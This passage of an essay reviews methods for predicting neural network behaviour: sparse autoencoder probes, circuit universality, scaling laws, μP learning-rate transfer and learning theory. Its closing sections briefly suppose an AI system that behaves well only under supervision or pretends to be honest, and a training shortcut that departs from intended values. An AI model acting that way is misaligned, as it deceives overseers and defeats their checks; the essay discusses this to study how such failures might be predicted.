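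A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The latents did help the team notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts ending in brackets. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found that probes based on sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods, including on new data, and that simpler methods could find such accidental differences too.

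After these and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In the comments on their report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment did not test what they thought it did, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not give better classifiers on new data. He would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. A team member replied that the size of the gap still implied that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

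I think Marks is right about the narrower point. The experiment also tested predictions of whether a request was harmful, not of what the model would do with it, and a request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded. Another commenter suggested predicting whether the model would refuse, which would test more directly whether latents help to forecast behaviour. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more interpretable feature will transfer better. The successful probe was purely correlative, and its varied training examples may have ruled out most of the coincidences that would have led to wrong predictions.

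### From one network to another

Developers replace their models often, so a mechanism found in one model would be much more useful if it also held in the next. The universality hypothesis in interpretability research is that similar features and circuits (groups of connected components that together perform a task) recur across networks. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat this hypothesis as unproven but note that, if it is true, findings from small networks may carry over to the largest ones.

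Many networks trained on modular addition use rotations, but *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit adopts. The finding that one network adds by rotation may therefore hold for the next network, but a more specific finding, such as that a particular unit uses frequency 42, probably won't.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the account of rotations to other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations. Later research found that even for modular addition, different training settings could produce mechanisms that looked qualitatively different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies them all. A more abstract description holds for more networks, but it leaves out details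 that might be necessary to predict particular errors.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one language model applies to another. Researchers don't agree on what makes two circuits the same. He proposes comparing five things: what the components do, when they develop in training, where they are in the network, how they interact with other components, and what geometric form they take in the weights or activations.

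Trott tried two of these comparisons on a simple component, an attention head that focuses on the token just before the current one. He examined four sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine training runs of each size from different random starting points. Such heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about two billion tokens of training text. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' position in the network varied much more than their timing, especially between sizes.

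This is encouraging evidence for a component that would be useful to almost any language model. But the models all came from one family and were trained on the same text, and the largest was about a twentieth the size of the Llama model that Huang and colleagues studied. Trott also measured only the heads' attention patterns, which do not fully establish what the heads do.

### Large models in 2026

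By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, but doing so does not explain a whole model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests miss. The open problems they list include scaling these methods up and establishing when findings generalise.

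At least one study has identified a strange failure before finding it by trial and error, as Soares asked. Li and colleagues cite this 2026 study, by Wes Gurnee and others, of how a language model performs a counting task. From the model's attention patterns, the researchers proposed a specific way it would fail, then built a "visual illusion" that confirmed their explanation. They predicted the failure from a mechanism, though only for one narrow skill.

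A competition announced in 2026 sets a much harder problem. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict whether a model that has correctly solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed on altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. The organisers can generate many of these versions because mathematicians have written out the steps of each solution as a program.

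The organisers tried two simple methods on a sample of problems, using a reasoning model with eight billion weights. A probe on the model's activations was right 58 per cent of the time, and a method based on signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69 per cent of the time. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points respectively, so the probe may be little better than guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. Neither method uses a known causal mechanism. To apply counterfactual simulation here, researchers would first need a causal account of how the model solves an olympiad problem.

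## Can a theory of training predict networks that have not yet been trained?

Mechanisms found inside a finished network do not help a developer who has yet to train one. Large training runs are too expensive to repeat, so the developer has to rely on small ones. They can extrapolate a trend from the small runs, which is a correlative method. They can also work out mathematically how training changes as a network grows, which gives a rule closer to a process-based model.

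### Extending a curve

The best-known fitted curves predict a network's test loss, its average error on data kept out of training. For a language model, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 2 means this probability was typically about 0.14.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how, within a family of network designs, the loss follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. For data, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, use the form

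L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−γ)

where D is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. L₀, A and γ all come from the fit.

Suppose a developer trains on 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens and fits L₀ = 1.5, A = 2 and γ = 0.30, with D in billions. Suppose also that the true value of γ is 0.27.

| Training tokens | Loss if γ = 0.30 | Loss if γ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.50 | 3.50 |
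| 10 billion | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| 100 billion | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 billion | 1.63 | 1.67 |

The forecast for the largest run is wrong by only 0.04, but the curve is so flat by then that reaching a loss of 1.63 would take about 28 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as the developer planned for.

Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent from the properties of the data and the network. Most proposed explanations involve structure in the data, but the network's design and the training algorithm may matter too. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* calls a derivation of the exponent desirable because the exponent is a single number that depends on everything in the training set-up, so a theory that got it right would probably have the right concepts. For now, the main reason to extend the curve is that it has held so far.

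### Deriving a learning rate

The learning rate sets how far training moves the weights at each step. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. In the usual set-up, the best rate falls as a network gets wider (has more units in each layer), so a rate chosen on a small network is too high for a wider one.

Maximal-update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, corrects for this. Consider a unit with C inputs. The weights are random at first, so many of the products of inputs and weights cancel, and their sum grows only as √C. Weights of size 1/√C therefore keep the sum about the same at any width. The first training updates don't cancel, because training chooses them to suit the inputs. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the sum changes by about C × η. To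 keep this change the same when the width grows by a factor m, the developer has to divide η by m:

η(large) = η(small) / m

If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rule divides it by 16 for the hidden layers at a width of 4,096, which gives 0.0005. In an early test on transformers, the best learning rate before this division stayed almost constant across widths.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, note that many openly documented language models have used variants of μP, and that the GPT-4 technical report cites one of the main μP papers. Their experiments, on language models with up to a billion weights, show that the rule often works for reasons other than those used to derive it. The argument above assumes that the updates add up while the existing weights cancel, but this difference disappears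 soon after training starts. From then on, updates should be the same size relative to the weights at every width, whereas μP makes them smaller in wider networks.

The rule works only because of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Over time, the size of the updates relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the strength of the decay. With m = 16, dividing only η by 16 would make the relative updates four times too small. Learning rates transfer well only if λ is also multiplied by 16, which leaves ηλ unchanged and so cancels the μP rule for most of training. Kosson and colleagues found that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that they could largely replace it by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

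So μP resembles Manabe and Wetherald's 1967 estimate, which was also close to the right answer partly because of things its authors had not intended. The rule is still useful, but its derivation is a poor guide to where it will stop working. Other recent tests are mixed in a similar way:

- *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) establishes transfer mathematically, but for networks without the nonlinear steps that real ones need.
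- *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that transfer broadly holds in networks that use only some of their weights for each token, although the best learning rate drifts slightly upwards with width.
- *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) reports reliable transfer in a case that violates the usual assumptions of the theory.
- *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds none in a recent transformer design until its authors rework the scaling, after which transfer is almost perfect. Researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer to networks with more layers.

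### When the fitted curve wins

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches. For the fitted approach, they trained networks with 550 million to 3 billion weights and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. In this formula, doubling the network size lowers the rate by 14 per cent, and doubling the data lowers it by 22 per cent. For the derived approach, they tuned a network with 2 billion weights and used an extended version of μP to convert its settings for larger networks. They then trained networks with 4 and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, once with each method's settings. At both sizes, the networks with the fitted learning rate did better on exam questions in English and Chinese.

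This result counts against μP as developers would use it, but less against the derivation for width. The target networks were trained on more data than the small one, and the 12-billion-parameter network was also deeper, so the comparison depended on rules that other researchers had added for those changes.

Formulas fitted to predict the best learning rate can also be inaccurate at larger scales. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 22 to 707 million weights on 5 to 100 billion tokens. On a logarithmic plot, the best learning rate followed a nearly straight line over short ranges but curved upwards at larger scales, so the line predicted values that were too low. In one case, they fitted the line to smaller networks with about a fifth of the computation of the final run. Using the predicted learning rate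 would have taken about 8 per cent more computation than using the best one.

The team did much better after changing the variable. In most layers of a modern network, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the effect of each training step depends on how far it turns the direction of the weights. When the team fitted this "effective" learning rate instead, the line was straighter and the penalty fell to about 2 per cent. Climate emulators benefit from relative humidity in the same way. In both cases, the fitted curve extrapolated further because someone who understood the process chose a better variable.

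### Average error and particular tasks

People care less about a larger language model's test loss than about whether it will be able to translate a contract or break into a computer system. Task performance is much harder to extrapolate than test loss.

One reason is that gradual improvement on each step of a problem can produce a sudden improvement in the share of problems solved. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A network that gets 60 per cent of steps right solves 0.6 per cent of the problems. At 80 per cent it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. Someone who had tested only the first network and smaller ones would have seen almost no improvement to extrapolate. Scoring each step separately would help, but it doesn't remove every such jump.

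*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. On just 18 of them (39 per cent), performance improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

The trend could also depend on choices that seem minor. In one comparison, when the loss was measured on web pages, networks trained on RedPajama, a mixed collection of text, seemed to learn to answer questions about a passage sooner than networks trained on web pages. The order reversed when the loss was measured on computer code. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

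Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and acknowledge that better methods may solve some of these problems. Their figure of 39 per cent comes from one collection of tasks, so it is weak evidence about how often forecasts fail in general. But it does show that a developer can't assume a task will follow the curve.

Later work seems more hopeful. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that networks trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. This is compatible with the irregular curves, because even if loss determines ability, the curve relating them may bend or jump beyond the losses anyone has reached. The condition about data also matters, because developers often change the data between generations of networks. Extending a curve across such a change is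 a no-analog forecast, even if the network is no larger.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think a proper theory is emerging, and they want to call it "learning mechanics". They base their case on five bodies of work.

The first consists of simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly. The smallest useful example multiplies its input by two weights in turn. If the weights start out equal and the right answer is s times the input, their product u grows during training as

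du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from u = 0.001, the network takes 1.0 units of time to learn half of a pattern with s = 4, and 3.5 units to learn half of a pattern with s = 1. Larger networks of this kind learn many patterns at once, but they learn the stronger ones sooner. Real networks also often learn simple things before complicated ones.

A second body of work studies networks of infinite width, much as physicists derive the gas laws by assuming an infinite number of molecules. The scaling of the weights determines whether such a network learns new internal representations during training or keeps its initial ones almost unchanged. This work produced μP, the scaling that lets a wide network keep learning new representations.

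Simple empirical laws are the third. They include scaling laws and a regularity in the curvature of the loss around the current weights. Along a direction with curvature h, one training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance x from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is more than 2/η, that factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in size at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about this limit and stays there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops rising, but they can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

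The fourth is the study of training settings, where μP is the main success. The last is universality, which here covers a network's overall behaviour as well as its internal features. For example, image generators with quite different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. However, how similar two networks look inside depends on the measure of similarity.

A mature learning mechanics would predict averages and other coarse descriptions of the training process, the network's internal representations and final weights, and its performance. Simon and colleagues also want the theory to include the limits of where it applies, which Newton's formula for momentum did not. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology. Interpretability could identify mechanisms, and learning mechanics could explain why they form during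 training.

### How useful has the theory been?

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some theory will exist but doubts that it will be useful or broad. The reviewer complains that the theory has mostly explained facts people already knew. μP is the notable exception, but even that rule can be found by experiment or from a very simple model. Deep learning engineers had told the reviewer that such theories were no use for large language models.

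Many language models have used μP, which is hard to reconcile with the engineers' view. But the reviewer is right that a developer could find the rule without the theory, and Kosson and colleagues' results suggest that the theory deserves less credit for the rule's success. Simon and colleagues concede that a full account of language models is far off. They expect partial theories to be useful in the meantime and count scaling laws and μP as early examples.

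A commenter under the review argued that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about large models, the important complexity probably lies in the data, and researchers need a theory of that. The reviewer replied that data can't be the whole explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. Simon and colleagues hold that a theory of training and a theory of data are both necessary. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by someone who likes the programme and works on it, reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far.

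### What a network will pursue

Even a perfect forecast of a network's loss would not show how the network will behave in unfamiliar conditions, which matters most for safety. The parenthesis networks were almost equally accurate on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, an AI system that has the goals its developers intended and one that behaves well only under supervision could have the same loss, learning rate and curvature.

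Simon and colleagues acknowledge this distance. They place a model's goals and personality at the level of psychology, which they call the level farthest from learning mechanics, with interpretability in between. *Quick Paper Review* says that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm inside any particular network, or of auditing one. Climate science shows that a theory of coarse quantities can be valuable without predicting everything. But global temperature is one of the things people need to know about the climate, whereas test loss is mainly a means of making a network more capable.

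*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing a mathematical science of how training data affect a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. Most current methods for making AI systems behave well work by changing the training data, for example by adding human judgements of which answers are better. Developers control the data and care about the behaviour, but have little understanding of how one leads to the other.

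Part of it exists in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It mostly covers Bayesian learning, in which one starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. For large n, the learner prefers the type of solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures how complex the solution is. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50.

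| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 | simple |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | complex |

With less data, training favors the simple solution even though it is less accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution may be a dangerous shortcut and the complex one what developers intended, since human values are complicated. In this example, more data fixes the problem. But if both solutions fit the training data equally well, with a loss of 0.10, the simple one is ahead by 368 at 10,000 examples and by 461 at 100,000, so more data of the same kind favors the shortcut more strongly. The developer would need examples on which the two solutions differ, just as the ecologist in the frost example needed a freezer.

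The theory is still far from predicting what an AI system will pursue. Developers don't train networks by Bayesian updating, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how small language models develop. The formula also compares only solutions that somebody has already described, and nobody can yet write down the solution that corresponds to honesty, or to pretending to be honest, in a network with billions of weights. The researchers acknowledge that such a science may prove intractable, or unnecessary if testing is enough. They reply that making earlier dangerous technologies safe took more than a shallow, empirical understanding of them.

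A modest first test would be to use the training strings for the parenthesis networks to predict, before training any of the networks, how many will learn the nesting rule.
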